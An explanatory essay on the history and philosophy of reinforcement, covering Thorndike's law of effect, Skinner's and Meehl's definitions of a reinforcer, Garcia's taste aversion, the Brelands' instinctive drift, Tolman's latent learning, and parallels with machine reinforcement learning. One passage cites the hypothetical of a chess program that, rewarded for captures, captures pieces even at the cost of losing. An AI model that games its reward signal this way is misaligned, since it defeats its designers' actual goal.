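# Can reward and reinforcement be defined without mental terms?

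## The question and the words it turns on

Reinforcement is the process by which a consequence makes the behaviour it follows more likely in similar circumstances. Psychologists study it in animals and people, and computer scientists have built many learning programs around a similar idea. Both groups describe it with everyday mental terms such as "reward", "goal" and "expectation". They disagree, among themselves and with philosophers, about whether they need these terms and what the terms mean in this context.

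A rat in a small chamber gets a food pellet whenever it presses a lever, and after a while it presses steadily. One explanation is that food has followed its presses in this chamber in the past. Another is that the rat wants food and expects pressing to bring it.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought there was a large difference between the two answers, though most people would give either one without noticing it. In an extract from *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 5*, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation posted in 2016, Skinner explains what a man does by the consequences that followed similar behaviour before, and refuses to explain it by the consequences still to come. According to an extract from *Cumulative Record*, which the foundation posted in 2021, a "mentalist" would add that the person has stored memories of past actions and their results, scans them, forms expectations, and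 so reaches an act of will that starts the behaviour.

The mentalist and Skinner agree that food followed the rat's earlier presses. The mentalist only adds mental steps between those presses and the present one, and needs fewer steps than Skinner lists. One can claim that the rat expects food without claiming that it scans its memories or performs acts of will, much as a person expects a floor to support them without thinking back over earlier floors.

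Even the leaner version goes beyond the history, because it attributes to the rat a present state that can be mistaken. If the experimenter unplugs the pellet dispenser overnight, the rat's expectation is false the next morning, but the facts about yesterday's pellets haven't changed. The explanation also needs both wanting and expecting. A rat should leave the lever alone if it expects pellets but doesn't want them, or if it badly wants them but expects none from this lever. Someone who cites only the history of presses and pellets has to account for the rat's need for food in some other way.

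### Learning from consequences

Psychologists call this operant, or instrumental, learning, and its basic scheme has three terms: a situation, a response and a consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* illustrates it with a hungry rat that presses a lever while a light is on. Food follows, and the rat becomes more likely to press the lever when it is hungry and the light is on again. The food is a reinforcer, meaning a stimulus or event that makes a response more likely in similar circumstances when it follows that response. Response strength is the usual name for what increases, and it covers how probable, frequent or persistent the response is. The law of effect is the general principle that consequences act on behaviour in this way.

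In operant learning, whether the animal gets food depends on what it does, whereas in classical conditioning food might follow a bell regardless of what the animal does.

*Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to include the situation when describing responses and their consequences. A rat cannot press a lever without encountering the lever's sight, position and feel, so every response comes with its own cues. Some experimenters tried to eliminate differences in cues between responses by having rats push a single rod either left or right, but a rat pushing left still encounters different spatial cues from a rat pushing right.

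The scheme often needs a fourth term. Food may work as a reinforcer only after the animal has gone without it. *Machine Psychology* (2024), a paper on building operant learning into an artificial reasoning system, uses the technical term "establishing operation" for such a condition. Instead of saying that the rat wants food, as a mentalist would, someone who explains its behavior by its history can cite the number of hours since its last meal. It is less clear whether those hours can explain everything that the wanting was supposed to explain.

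Machine reinforcement learning keeps the outline of the scheme and replaces the parts. In place of the rat there is a policy, a rule (often a neural network) that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy produces an action, a number called the reward signal arrives, and a training procedure changes the policy. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, give the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. Each can counts +1, and each time somebody has to rescue the robot with a flat battery counts −3. In the simplest training procedures the reward signal acts as a multiplier:

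change in the policy's settings = step size × reward signal × the direction that makes the action just taken more probable

A signal of +1 therefore makes the action more probable in that situation. A signal of −3 moves the settings three times as far the other way, and zero leaves them unchanged. Most procedures replace the bare reward signal with something more elaborate, but the loop is the same. Nothing in the loop corresponds closely to the pellet. Sutton and Barto point out that they treat reward as a number, not as an object or event in the world around the learner.

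### States that are about something

In this dispute, "want" and "expect" are called mentalistic words, as are "believe" and "aim", because they describe a state by what it is about. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the examples of a thought about a piano, which is directed at a piano, and the desire that a mosquito buzz off, which is directed at the mosquito and at the possibility of its leaving. The term has little to do with doing things on purpose, since beliefs and fears have intentionality just as intentions do.

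States of this sort can be directed at things that don't exist, whereas ordinary physical relations hold only between things that do. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* uses these examples and quotes the philosopher Franz Brentano, who noticed that a cause and its effect must both exist too. So the pellets in the first explanation of the rat are real pellets that dropped into the tray on particular occasions, while the pellet the rat expects may never drop.

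Statements about what a rat does and statements about what it expects also differ in how they can be reworded. Suppose a technician called Maria installed the lever. A rat that presses the lever then presses the thing Maria installed. But if the rat expects food from pressing the lever, it does not follow that it expects food from pressing the thing Maria installed, because it knows nothing about Maria. Anyone who reports what the rat expects therefore has to describe the lever in a way that fits the rat's own view of it, while someone who only counts presses can use any accurate description.

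Some mental words, such as "pleasure" and "pain", name feelings, and philosophers disagree about whether every feeling is about something. A theorist could remove every "want" and "expect" from a definition and still rely on a feeling. A thing can also be about something only because people gave it that meaning, as a signpost is about the next village. The same might be true of a number inside a program that its programmer has labelled "value", or the number might be about something in its own right.

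### "Expectation" and "objective"

Both of these words have a mental sense and a mathematical one.

In the mental sense an expectation is an anticipation: the rat presses and is ready for a pellet. In the mathematical sense it is an average weighted by probability. Suppose the lever delivers four pellets on a quarter of presses, at random, and nothing on the others. The expectation per press is

¼ × 4 + ¾ × 0 = 1 pellet.

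The mathematical expectation is one pellet per press, although no single press delivers exactly one. A rat that anticipated exactly one pellet would therefore be wrong every time. The expectation is an average weighted by probability, and it would be the same if there were no rat in the chamber and nobody calculated it.

Writers on reinforcement learning often shift quickly between the mental and mathematical senses of "expect". Sutton and Barto introduce the value of a situation through the future rewards that "can be expected", then restate it more precisely as expected return, a weighted average of total future reward. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains the same formula as how much reward "I can expect" and, a sentence later, calls the averaging operation in it "the expectation". This doesn't affect the mathematics, but readers may conclude that because the formula contains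 an expectation, something in the machine is expecting.

A third item falls between these two and causes much of the trouble. A program can store a running estimate of the weighted average and correct it as results come in. This estimate is a physical state of the machine, so it is more than a fact about probabilities, but it is not obviously an anticipation. Sutton and Barto seem aware of the difficulty, since they put "expectation" in quotation marks when they describe a learned model that takes one situation and produces the situation likely to come next.

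"Objective" also has an everyday sense and a technical one. An office manager who wants the floor clear of cans has an objective in the everyday sense, a goal. When a statistician fits a straight line to some points, the objective, or objective function, is the sum of the squared distances from the points to the line, which the fitting procedure minimizes. Calling this sum an objective does not imply that the line wants to be near the points. In reinforcement learning, the objective function is usually the expected total of the reward signal, and the designer's mathematics describes a procedure that increases it.

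The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "objective" in both senses in one sentence: "The objective of an RL agent is to optimize a specific objective". The first "objective" is a goal attributed to the agent, and the second is a formula. The two can differ, and the designer's own goal can differ from both. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might find a way to capture them even if that meant losing the game. The designer wanted wins, but the objective function counted captures. Neither fact determines what the trained program aims at, if it aims at anything.

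Sutton and Barto propose a connection between the senses. Their "reward hypothesis" is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. This is a substantial claim about goals, and someone could reject it while accepting every equation in the book.

### Three questions that people run together

The question is whether we can define "reinforcer" without using mental terms. We can't if a reinforcer is something the animal wants or enjoys. But if it is whatever makes a response more frequent by following it, someone can identify a reinforcer by counting lever presses, without having any opinion about the rat's mind. It is still an open question whether this kind of definition picks out the right things, and whether calling something a reinforcer would then explain anything.

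Mental explanations of behaviour may also be circular, if they take for granted the intelligence that needs explaining. A mentalist says that the rat presses because it wants food and expects pressing to bring it. That explains the pressing only if the rat also tends to do what will get it what it wants, given what it expects. This assumption usually goes unstated, and it is a fair description of a sensible creature. Skinner made a complaint of this general kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that activities such as classifying and thinking are themselves behaviour, only internal, so a psychologist who appeals to them has left behaviour unexplained. The same entry calls his view extreme and contestable, and notes that many who called themselves behaviourists did not share it.

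How much the charge of circularity matters depends on whether mental words are used to describe behaviour or to explain it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), examined systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. In 1987 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes compared Dennett with Donald Griffin, who studied animal behaviour. She found that Griffin used mental words to explain what animals do, while Dennett used them to describe it. Someone who uses "expects" to describe what a rat can do has less to justify than someone who says the expectation causes the rat to press the lever. But Dennett's opening sentence mentions explaining as well as predicting, so the distinction is not entirely clear.

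The question of wording is whether the words in a machine's learning algorithm are mental words at all. A programmer could rename "reward" as *x* and "value" as *v* throughout, and the program would run exactly as before. This is decent evidence that the training procedure does not depend on the words' ordinary meanings. It is no evidence either way about whether the trained system has states that are about something, since renaming the variables would leave any such states in place.

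Answering yes to one of these three questions does not settle the other two. Suppose an experimenter can identify reinforcers purely by counting responses. Both Skinner and a psychologist convinced that rats have expectations could use the resulting list. But the list would not resolve their disagreement about circularity, or help decide whether "value" in a computer program is a mental word.

If mental explanations are instead circular, it still doesn't follow that "reinforcer" can be defined without mental words, because both projects might fail. A related project did run into difficulty. Some philosophers tried to translate mental words into descriptions of behaviour, and critics replied that the translations brought in further mental words. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, arriving at the dentist's at two o'clock shows a belief that the appointment is at two only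 in someone who desires to be on time. This is a problem for translating "believe", but someone who defines "reinforcer" by counting presses is trying to do without that word and doesn't need to translate it. The charge of circularity applies to learning algorithms only if the words used to describe them are mental words, and whether they are is the question of wording itself.

Suppose the words in the algorithm are mental words, so that a program with a stored value estimate really does expect something. We could then explain one case of expectation by a known mechanism, without presupposing intelligence. To explain the rat's pressing in the same way, someone would still have to show that rats have a mechanism of that kind, and we would be no closer to defining "reinforcer".

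## 1898 to 1950: Defining a reinforcer by its effect on behaviour

Edward Thorndike, the American psychologist who named the law of effect, aimed partly to find out what animals feel while they act in his 1898 study of cats, dogs and chicks. He had not set out to avoid mental terms. *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911) reprinted the study with a fuller statement of the law, and the later text relies less on feelings than the earlier one.

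Thorndike distrusted the animal stories other writers relied on. He pointed out that people repeat the story of a dog that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers, but nobody writes to a scientific magazine about the hundreds of dogs that get lost. So he put hungry cats in boxes, with food in sight outside. A simple act, such as clawing down a loop of wire or turning a wooden button, opened the door. Most cats clawed, bit and squeezed at whatever they could reach, sometimes for eight or ten minutes, and eventually hit on the right act by accident. Thorndike fed the cat, put it back and timed it again. In the box with a wire loop at the front, cat 12 took 160 seconds to get out the first time, then 30, 90 and 60. On its 24th trial it took 7 seconds. In Thorndike's account, failure gradually stamps out the useless impulses, while "the resulting pleasure" stamps in the successful one.

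According to the law of effect, as Thorndike stated it in 1911, when an animal makes various responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and are more likely to recur there. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs by the animal's behaviour, although "satisfaction" sounds like the name of a feeling. It is a state the animal "does nothing to avoid", and the animal often does things that "attain and preserve it". An annoying state is one the animal commonly avoids and abandons.

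### Whether "attain" and "avoid" are words of purpose

Reward and reinforcement can be defined without mental terms. In a 1936 address, Hull, another American learning theorist, said that one mark of purposive behaviour is that organisms strive to attain advantageous states of affairs. Thorndike's definition, though, does not use the word "strive".

If Thorndike's verbs are read as implying no purpose, his definition counts too many states as satisfying. On this reading, an animal attains a state if its behaviour brings that state about. A cat that knocks over a vase has then attained a broken vase, and a sleeping cat does nothing to avoid a draught. Neither the breakage nor the draught need be satisfying in the sense the law requires.

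It is better to read the definition as describing a pattern over many occasions. The cat gets to the fish by different routes from different starting points, stops searching when it arrives, and goes back if someone moves it away. An observer can record all this, but it is also the sort of pattern that leads people to say the cat wants fish. So Thorndike's definition needs no report of a feeling, but it does need behaviour that looks purposive. It does not settle whether purpose is anything more than such a pattern.

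Thorndike also guessed at a mechanism. He suggested that a neurone keeps connections that favour its own life processes, such as absorbing food and excreting waste, and weakens those that hinder them. This would explain how alcohol can satisfy a man it harms, since what is bad for the body might suit the neurones at the time. But he wrote that neurones "choose their immediate advantage" and that people must trick them into allowing exercise in freezing weather. Although he presumably meant this loosely, he was now applying the language of purpose to the cat's cells instead of the cat. To replace that language, he would have needed a physical account of the synapse, which he admitted was still a matter for hypothesis.

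### The charge of circularity

Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, accepted that Thorndike had removed pleasure from his definition, but thought this had weakened the law. He wrote that a critic could reword the definition as "The animal does what it does because it does it," though he conceded that this was probably not entirely fair. He argued that experimenters can usually find out whether something satisfies an animal only by running a learning experiment, so they can't then give the satisfaction as the cause of the learning.

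The psychologist Ernest Hilgard made a reasonable reply to this on Thorndike's behalf in 1948. Whether an animal seeks something can be observed separately from whether it becomes more likely to repeat what it did before getting it. Someone can watch a cat approach fish and stay with it, and then check whether acts that lead to fish become more frequent. They might not, so the law makes a testable claim.

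But Thorndike's group did not make the separate observation. In their experiments with people, as Postman noted, they assumed that hearing "Right" or winning a little money was satisfying. Someone who hears "Right" may only be getting information. Thorndike's later theory made the problem worse by attributing learning to an "O.K. reaction", an unknown reaction of neurones that a satisfier arouses and that strengthens connections. Nobody could measure this reaction, and an experimenter could infer it only after the learning had happened.

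Postman concluded that the law of effect would lose most of its force if it were separated from its origins in pleasure. Without pleasure or the relief of tension, he argued, the law is only the truism that what follows a response somehow influences later responses. He preferred to keep "satisfaction" and find an independent definition for it.

### Definitions that Meehl set aside

In 1950 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* whether the law needed such an independent definition. He began with the definitions already proposed.

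He dismissed the oldest candidate, felt pleasure, rather quickly. People often have motives that are unconscious or that they can't put into words, so their reports of pleasure would miss much of what reinforces them, and rats give no reports at all.

A physical definition would pick out reinforcers by some property of the stimulus, such as its chemistry. But food, water, a mate and switching off a light have no obvious physical property in common. Anyone looking for one would have to examine known reinforcers, and so would first need some other way to identify them. Meehl thought physical properties would become useful after that had been done.

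The most serious candidate was Hull's proposal, drive reduction. He held that a need arises when the body lacks something necessary for survival or is far from the best conditions, such as the best temperature. The need produces a characteristic discharge in the receptors. If this discharge diminishes at about the same time as a response occurs in the presence of a stimulus, the stimulus becomes more likely to evoke that response. Hull knew that animals learn a great deal without immediate relief of a bodily need. He accounted for these cases with secondary reinforcement, in which a stimulus that has regularly accompanied the relief of a need becomes a reinforcer itself.

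Drive reduction would have defined reinforcers without mental terms, identified them in advance and explained why they reinforce, but Meehl objected that nobody could say what the relevant bodily events were. Experiments on animals with severed visceral nerves had shown that even hunger was not the same as stomach contractions. There was almost no physiology to explain why another rat's company, or turning off a light, was reinforcing. Psychologists inferred an animal's needs from what changed its behaviour, so in practice they had to identify the reinforcer before the need.

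### Skinner's definition

The remaining option was to define a reinforcer by its effect on behaviour, as Skinner had done in 1938. In a passage Meehl quotes, Skinner wrote that a reinforcing stimulus is "defined as such by its power to produce the resulting ...". Psychologists classify stimuli as reinforcing or not according to whether they produce that change.

Skinner described the test in 1953, in the passage of his book that circulates as *Empirical Law from Science and Human Behavior*. The experimenter counts how often a response occurs, then arranges for some event to follow it and counts again. If the response has become more frequent, the event is a reinforcer for that organism under those conditions. Skinner saw nothing circular in classifying events by their effects, but he thought it would be circular to then say that the event strengthens the response *because* it is reinforcing.

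To count as a reinforcer, a stimulus must cause the increase in responding, which a count of responses alone may not show. A rat might press a lever more after eating because it has warmed up. Epstein (1978), in *Reinforcement, explanation, and B. F. Skinner*, therefore reserves the word "reinforcement" for cases in which a response increases because, and only because, the stimulus follows it. On this definition, reinforcement is an observed relation, and Epstein denied that there is any reinforcement "hypothesis" to argue about.

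This definition avoids mental terms and circularity. But Postman's worry remains in another form. If "reinforcer" just means something that strengthens the response it follows, it is unclear what the law of effect adds.

### A Martian and some sunflower seeds

Meehl noticed that "circular" has two ordinary meanings. A definition is circular if it uses the word it defines, and a proof is circular if it assumes its conclusion. Skinner's definition is circular in neither sense, because "stimulus", "response" and "increase" can all be explained without mentioning reinforcement, and nobody was trying to prove the law by assuming it.

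The definition still had an uncomfortable feature, which Meehl called a pseudo-circularity. Whenever an animal acts, something changes, if only the feeling in its own muscles. If the act then becomes more frequent, it seems that one of those changes was by definition a reinforcer, and so the law could never fail.

To get rid of this impression, Meehl imagined a clever Martian who has never felt a need or a satisfaction. The Martian watches a rat run repeatedly through a T-maze, where it must turn left or right at the end of an alley. At first the rat turns each way about equally often. After a number of runs, it turns right nearly every time.

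The Martian wonders whether something that follows a right turn is responsible, and makes a list. A right turn brings the rat nearer to a green wall, twists its body to the right, and puts it in a wooden box with knots in the wood. It takes the rat closer to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus. It also brings the rat to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one by one with other rats. Repainting the wall or turning the maze round makes no difference, but without the seeds no preference develops. The seeds work well only if the rat has gone without food for a while, so the Martian includes the feeding schedule and arrives at a law:

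*In a rat that has not eaten for 23 hours, right turns in this maze increase if sunflower seeds follow them.*

Meehl called this a situational law because it concerns one response in one setting. The law could have been false. He then introduced the word "reinforcer" for any stimulus that has the same role as the seeds in such a law. This is only a naming convention, so it does not guarantee that reinforcers exist.

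The Martian next tests whether the seeds also strengthen pressing a lever, pulling a chain, rolling a marble and gnawing through paper, and finds that they do. Meehl calls a stimulus trans-situational if it will strengthen any response the species can learn. To avoid circularity, he has to define "learnable" without mentioning reinforcers. He counts a response as learnable if experience of any kind, as opposed to surgery, drugs or growing up, can increase its strength.

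The Martian repeats all this with water, mates and other reinforcers, and in each case finds the same generality. It now states what Meehl called the Weak Law of Effect:

*All reinforcers are trans-situational.*

It might also be tempted by something much bolder, the Strong Law of Effect:

*Every learned increase in the strength of a response requires a trans-situational reinforcer.*

Postman's truism was that the results of behaviour affect later behaviour. The Weak Law is much stronger, because with it we can predict from seeing sunflower seeds reinforce behaviour once, in a maze, that they will also reinforce pressing a lever, before any rat has touched the lever.

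### What would refute the two laws

Refuting the Weak Law requires a stimulus that strengthens one response but not another that the animal can learn. Suppose food strengthens lever pressing but not chain pulling in some species. That alone proves little, since the animals may be unable to learn chain pulling. But if water strengthens chain pulling when they are thirsty, then they can learn it, and the failure of food counts against the law.

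Meehl limited the law to cases where the animal can perceive the cues, is capable of the task, and has no strong competing behaviour. One could hardly train a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room, put it in a box, and come back for a food reward, because it would eat the liver. A defender of the law could abuse this last condition by blaming every failure on competing behaviour, so Meehl required the investigator to be able to say what the competing response is.

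The Strong Law would be refuted if an animal learned something and a thorough search found no trans-situational reinforcer, or if the animal learned just as well in the same setting after the experimenter had removed the reinforcer. Someone defending the law can call a change that followed the response the reinforcer only if that change also strengthens other responses. This requirement prevents the law from being true by definition, and I think it is the best idea in Meehl's paper.

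Meehl considered an awkward case in which rats turn right more and more often, whatever the external result. Turning right might then be reinforcing itself. He thought this explanation could be tested, though it sounds like a dodge, by artificially producing the sensations of a right turn and seeing whether they strengthen lifting a paw. He also acknowledged that the Strong Law would be hard to refute in practice so long as it mentions no amounts or times.

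### The comparison with force

Physicists can define force as whatever accelerates a mass, with its size given by mass times acceleration. It is then trivially true that a force acts wherever a mass accelerates, but physicists still have to discover where forces occur. Ørsted, for example, discovered that a wire carrying a current exerts a force on a compass needle. In the same way, a reinforcer is defined by its effect on behaviour, and psychologists have to find out which events have that effect. Meehl mentioned a colleague's preliminary finding that the click of an empty food dispenser could reinforce a rat that had never had the chance to associate the click with food, which no one would have expected from the definition alone.

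Meehl thought that if a glass floated off the table at a séance, physicists would conclude that some unknown kind of force was acting, not that the glass had accelerated without a force. A psychologist who likewise inferred an unknown reinforcer for every surprising piece of learning would make the Strong Law unfalsifiable. Meehl's version rules this out by requiring that the supposed reinforcer also strengthen other responses. Physics also had general laws, which psychology lacked, that give the size of a force in advance from charges, masses and distances, whereas the Martian has mostly a list of reinforcers.

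Still, a list can support explanations. A spring on the other side can explain why a door keeps closing. Likewise, the sunflower seeds that followed can explain why a rat learned to roll a marble, given that seeds have strengthened other behaviour in other rats. This is compatible with Skinner's warning against saying that seeds strengthen behaviour because they are reinforcing. Meehl instead explains the marble rolling by the seeds and by what earlier experiments found about them.

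### Sweet water and bright, noisy water

The Weak Law was an empirical claim, and within about fifteen years there was evidence that it was too simple. While studying low doses of radiation, John Garcia found that rats drank less from the plastic bottles in the radiation chamber than from the glass bottles in their home cages. He suspected that the taste of the water was the reason, which led some years later to the experiment in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966).

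Domjan (2015) describes the design in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. Rats licked a spout that gave them water with a mild taste of saccharin, and each lick also set off lights and noise. Some rats then received a foot shock, while others were made ill by radiation or an injection of lithium. After several such trials, the experimenters tested the taste on its own and the lights and noise on their own. The shocked rats showed a much stronger aversion to the lights and noise than to the taste. The rats that had been ill showed the opposite pattern.

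The result depended on the combination of cue and consequence. Saccharin was not an ineffective cue in general, since it worked well with illness, and illness was not an ineffective consequence. This crossed pattern is close to what a refutation of the Weak Law requires.

The original experiment had no control groups, however, so illness might simply have made rats wary of tastes in general, and shock might have made them wary of lights. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but are brief, and in 1981 they ruled out these effects as the explanation. They paired one cue once with either shock or illness for each rat, and a day later gave the rat the other unpleasant event without the cue, so all the conditioned rats had experienced both shock and illness. On the test several days later, rats almost completely avoided the light if shock had followed it and the taste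 if illness had followed it. Rats showed no evidence of learning when illness had followed the light or shock had followed the taste.

These experiments measured aversions, while Meehl's law is about strengthening, so they don't strictly refute it. But they undermine its assumption that a consequence which works in one setting will work in any other the animal can perceive, because the rats could perceive both kinds of cue. Meehl had said that exceptions would not be particularly serious if psychologists could describe them and generalise about them, which they could in this case. Thorndike had allowed for something similar in 1911, when he listed the readiness of a response to be connected with a situation among the "other things" that have to be equal, though he found this condition hard to illustrate.

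### Pigs, raccoons and coins

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, trained animals for shop displays and tourist attractions. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) reported that they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly successfully, but that some of the trained behaviour deteriorated in a peculiar way.

They taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for each food reward. A pig would do this briskly at first. Over weeks or months it began to drop the coin, root at it, toss it in the air and root at it again. In the end it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and no longer earned enough food for the day. Making the pigs hungrier did not help. Pig after pig did the same. A raccoon learned to put one coin in a box, though it was somewhat reluctant to let go. When it had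 to deposit two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together, and the rubbing got worse even though it earned no food.

Breland and Breland interpreted this as the behaviour each species naturally uses to get food. Pigs root, and raccoons rub and wash their prey. The Brelands named the tendency "instinctive drift" and called their cases "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory". These are trainers' reports without control groups, but the effects were large enough to ruin the displays.

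On a generous reading, Meehl's Weak Law survives the Brelands' findings. The Brelands rejected the assumption that all responses are about equally easy to condition to all stimuli, but Meehl had never made it. His law requires only that a reinforcer produce some increase in a response, and food did get the pigs to carry coins. He could also have classed rooting as a strong competing response, as with the cat and the liver, and the Brelands could say exactly what that response was. But the findings do contradict the prediction most people would draw from the law, that behaviour will persist as long as food keeps following it.

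The raccoon is harder to reconcile with the Strong Law, because its rubbing increased without earning food. A defender of the law would have to say that the increase was not learned, or that rubbing reinforces itself. One could check the second reply with Meehl's test, by seeing whether the feel of rubbing two coins together can strengthen an unrelated response. The Brelands did not report such a test.

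### What counts as the same response

All these laws rely on counting responses, so they depend on a decision about which movements are instances of the same response. Meehl said that defining "response" presents "terrible difficulties" and postponed discussing them.

A rat can press a lever with its left paw, its right paw or both, and no two presses are quite alike. Epstein notes that Skinner dealt with this variety by defining a class of responses by its measurable effects. Any movement that pushes the lever down therefore counts as a lever press, and the apparatus records it. This raises the question of whether defining responses by what they achieve reintroduces purpose.

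Grouping lever presses by their effect does not by itself introduce a mental term. We can likewise group a landslide, a fallen tree and a flood as events that block a road, without supposing that any of them happened in order to block it.

Skinner took seriously the possibility that a class of responses might be arbitrary. In 1938 he wrote that one could group together all the movements that shift a rat's centre of gravity northwards, but the group would be useless. His criterion was orderly data. If the experimenter counts lever presses of every style together, their rate changes smoothly as food is given or withheld. The curve is rougher if only presses of one particular style are counted. Experiments therefore support treating "pressing the lever" as a class. By the same criterion, Skinner refused to adopt everyday words such as "hiding" until someone had shown that they too named an orderly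 class.

This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't explain why the increase extends beyond the movements that food has followed to others that have the same effect on the lever. It may spread because the movements resemble one another, or because they begin from the same sight of the lever. Or the rat may have learned something about what pressing brings. We can't distinguish these possibilities by counting presses. Psychologists who spoke of expectancy had the last one in mind, over Skinner's objections.

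Thorndike let some cats out of his boxes whenever they licked or scratched themselves, acts that had no mechanical connection with the door. The cats learned to do this, but the lick shrank to a turn of the head with a flick of the tongue, and the scratch to a brief wave of the paw. If the door then stayed shut, the cat did not try again at once, although it would have done so with a thumb latch. Thorndike said he did not know why. Without a lever or latch to define the response, the experimenter had to decide when a lick had become too slight to count.

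### Why these events reinforce

Skinner's definition and Meehl's laws together show that "reinforcer" can be used in scientific laws without mentioning wanting or pleasure. The laws are testable, and in places they seem to be false. They don't explain why sunflower seeds reinforce a rat's behaviour when knots in the wood do not. Hull had tried to explain this by drive reduction, so setting aside drive reduction meant giving up his explanation.

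Meehl thought it irrational to expect a definition to provide such information, since scientists cannot know what the world is like before investigating it. He expected generalisations to accumulate, for instance that non-toxic substances containing sugar reinforce the behaviour of animals from rats to people. Skinner was less hopeful. In the 1953 passage he denied that reinforcing events share any particular physical property, and held that knowing an animal has inherited a capacity for reinforcement does not help to predict the effect of an untried stimulus. From 1959 the psychologist David Premack tried to predict what would reinforce behaviour from how much an animal engages in one activity compared with another.

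Saying that the rat wants seeds would not be enough either, because someone would still have to explain why rats want seeds and not knots. The lack of an explanation was easy to overlook when the consequence was familiar. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper on sweet and noisy water, and that one referee complained that Garcia and Koelling did not know how reinforcement by X-rays worked. Garcia remarked that the referee was apparently satisfied that everyone knew how it worked with shock.

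## 1930 to 1954: Expectancy in rats and Skinner's objection to it

A count of lever presses does not show whether a rat has learned what pressing produces. Edward Tolman, who worked at Berkeley from 1918, thought experimenters could find this out by watching rats in the right conditions. Ritchie (1964), in *Edward Chace Tolman*, credits him as the first to recognise that understanding animal behaviour required experiments on purpose and knowledge.

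Tolman did not want to bring back introspection, the method in which people report on their own minds. Tolman (1922) listed growing doubts about it among the reasons behaviourism was spreading. But he disliked John Watson's version of behaviourism, which reduced behaviour to muscle contractions and gland secretions. Delmore (2025) in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* traces this dislike to Tolman's teachers at Harvard, who accepted physiology but did not want it to take over psychology.

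According to a review of Tolman's 1932 book, *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, he defined purpose by persistence and docility. A cat is persistent if it keeps trying different routes until it reaches a fish. It is docile, meaning teachable, if it takes the better routes sooner when it tries again later. Even the single-celled *Paramecium* can meet both conditions, so the definition doesn't require a complex mind. The reviewer approved, and thought psychologists should be able to use such words "without trembling from fear of metaphysical bogeys".

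Hull preferred a purely physical account. In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937), first given as an address in 1936, he quoted a comparison by the psychologist Albert Weiss. A raindrop may fall from leaf to leaf and then run over or under the ground, but virtually every drop eventually reaches the ocean. One could call reaching the ocean the drop's purpose, but this would mean only that drops do reach it.

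The comparison works well against persistence, since water also flows round obstacles. It works less well against docility, Tolman's second condition, because a drop that took a slow route down the hill does not take a faster one after the next rainfall. The docility condition therefore limits purpose to things that learn, and it made Tolman's account of purpose depend on what animals learn.

Tolman treated expectancy in the same way. In 1928 the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh let a monkey watch him hide a piece of banana under a cup, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. Monkeys would usually eat lettuce, but this one left it and kept searching. Tolman took such disruption as evidence that the animal had expected banana. Without knowing what the monkey feels, an observer can record the search and check that it does not happen when lettuce was under the cup all along.

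### Ten days without food

Tolman and Charles Honzik published their best-known experiment in 1930, a year after Hugh Blodgett published a similar one. They ran each hungry rat once a day through a maze with many blind alleys and counted the wrong turns.

One group of rats found food at the end of every run, and a second group never found any. The third group found none for ten days, then found it every day from day 11. The rats that were always fed made fewer errors day by day. Those that were never fed improved slightly but still made many errors, and the third group did much the same until day 11. On day 12 its errors fell sharply, as the curves in Macmillan's *Latent Learning* show. From then on, it did as well as the rats that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*.

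The food on day 11 came at the end of the run, so it could not reduce errors before day 12. By then the switched rats had eaten in the maze once. The always-fed rats had also eaten there once before their run on day 2, but they still made many errors on that run. The main difference was that the switched rats had already walked through the maze ten times without food, so they must have learned something on those runs. Tolman called this latent learning, because it did not show in their behaviour until they had a reason to use it.

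This was awkward for anyone who held that learning requires reinforcement, as Hull did. A textbook chapter, *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, gives the formula from his theory of 1943 for the strength of a habit after N reinforced trials:

habit strength = 1 − 10^(−iN)

Here i is the animal's learning rate, which Hull measured as 0.0305 in one experiment. At that rate, habit strength is about 0.07 after one reinforced trial and 0.54 after eleven. If only the food counted as reinforcement, the always-fed rats should have been far ahead on day 12. With a much higher learning rate, the two groups should have performed about equally that day, but the always-fed rats should also have been nearly perfect on day 2.

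The experiment is consistent with Skinner's definition of a reinforcer, since food still made correct turns more frequent. But it challenges the stronger claim that nothing is learned without a reinforcer. The unfed rats did improve a little, though, so something may have reinforced their runs, perhaps being lifted out of the maze. Anyone who proposes this should be able to show that being lifted out strengthens other responses too, as Meehl required of a trans-situational reinforcer.

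The result is also weaker evidence for a map than textbooks sometimes suggest. According to both captions, Tolman concluded that the rats had learned the layout of the maze, but a rat could do equally well by learning a sequence of turns. A later experiment seemed to give stronger evidence. Rats learned a roundabout path to food, then faced a set of paths that fanned out from the starting area, and some took the one that pointed straight at the food's old position. Delmore points out that a lamp shone on the goal in both stages, so the rats could have headed for the light. That objection does not work against the 1930 experiment, because if a visible landmark helped the rats find their way, it would have helped as much on day 10 as on day 12.

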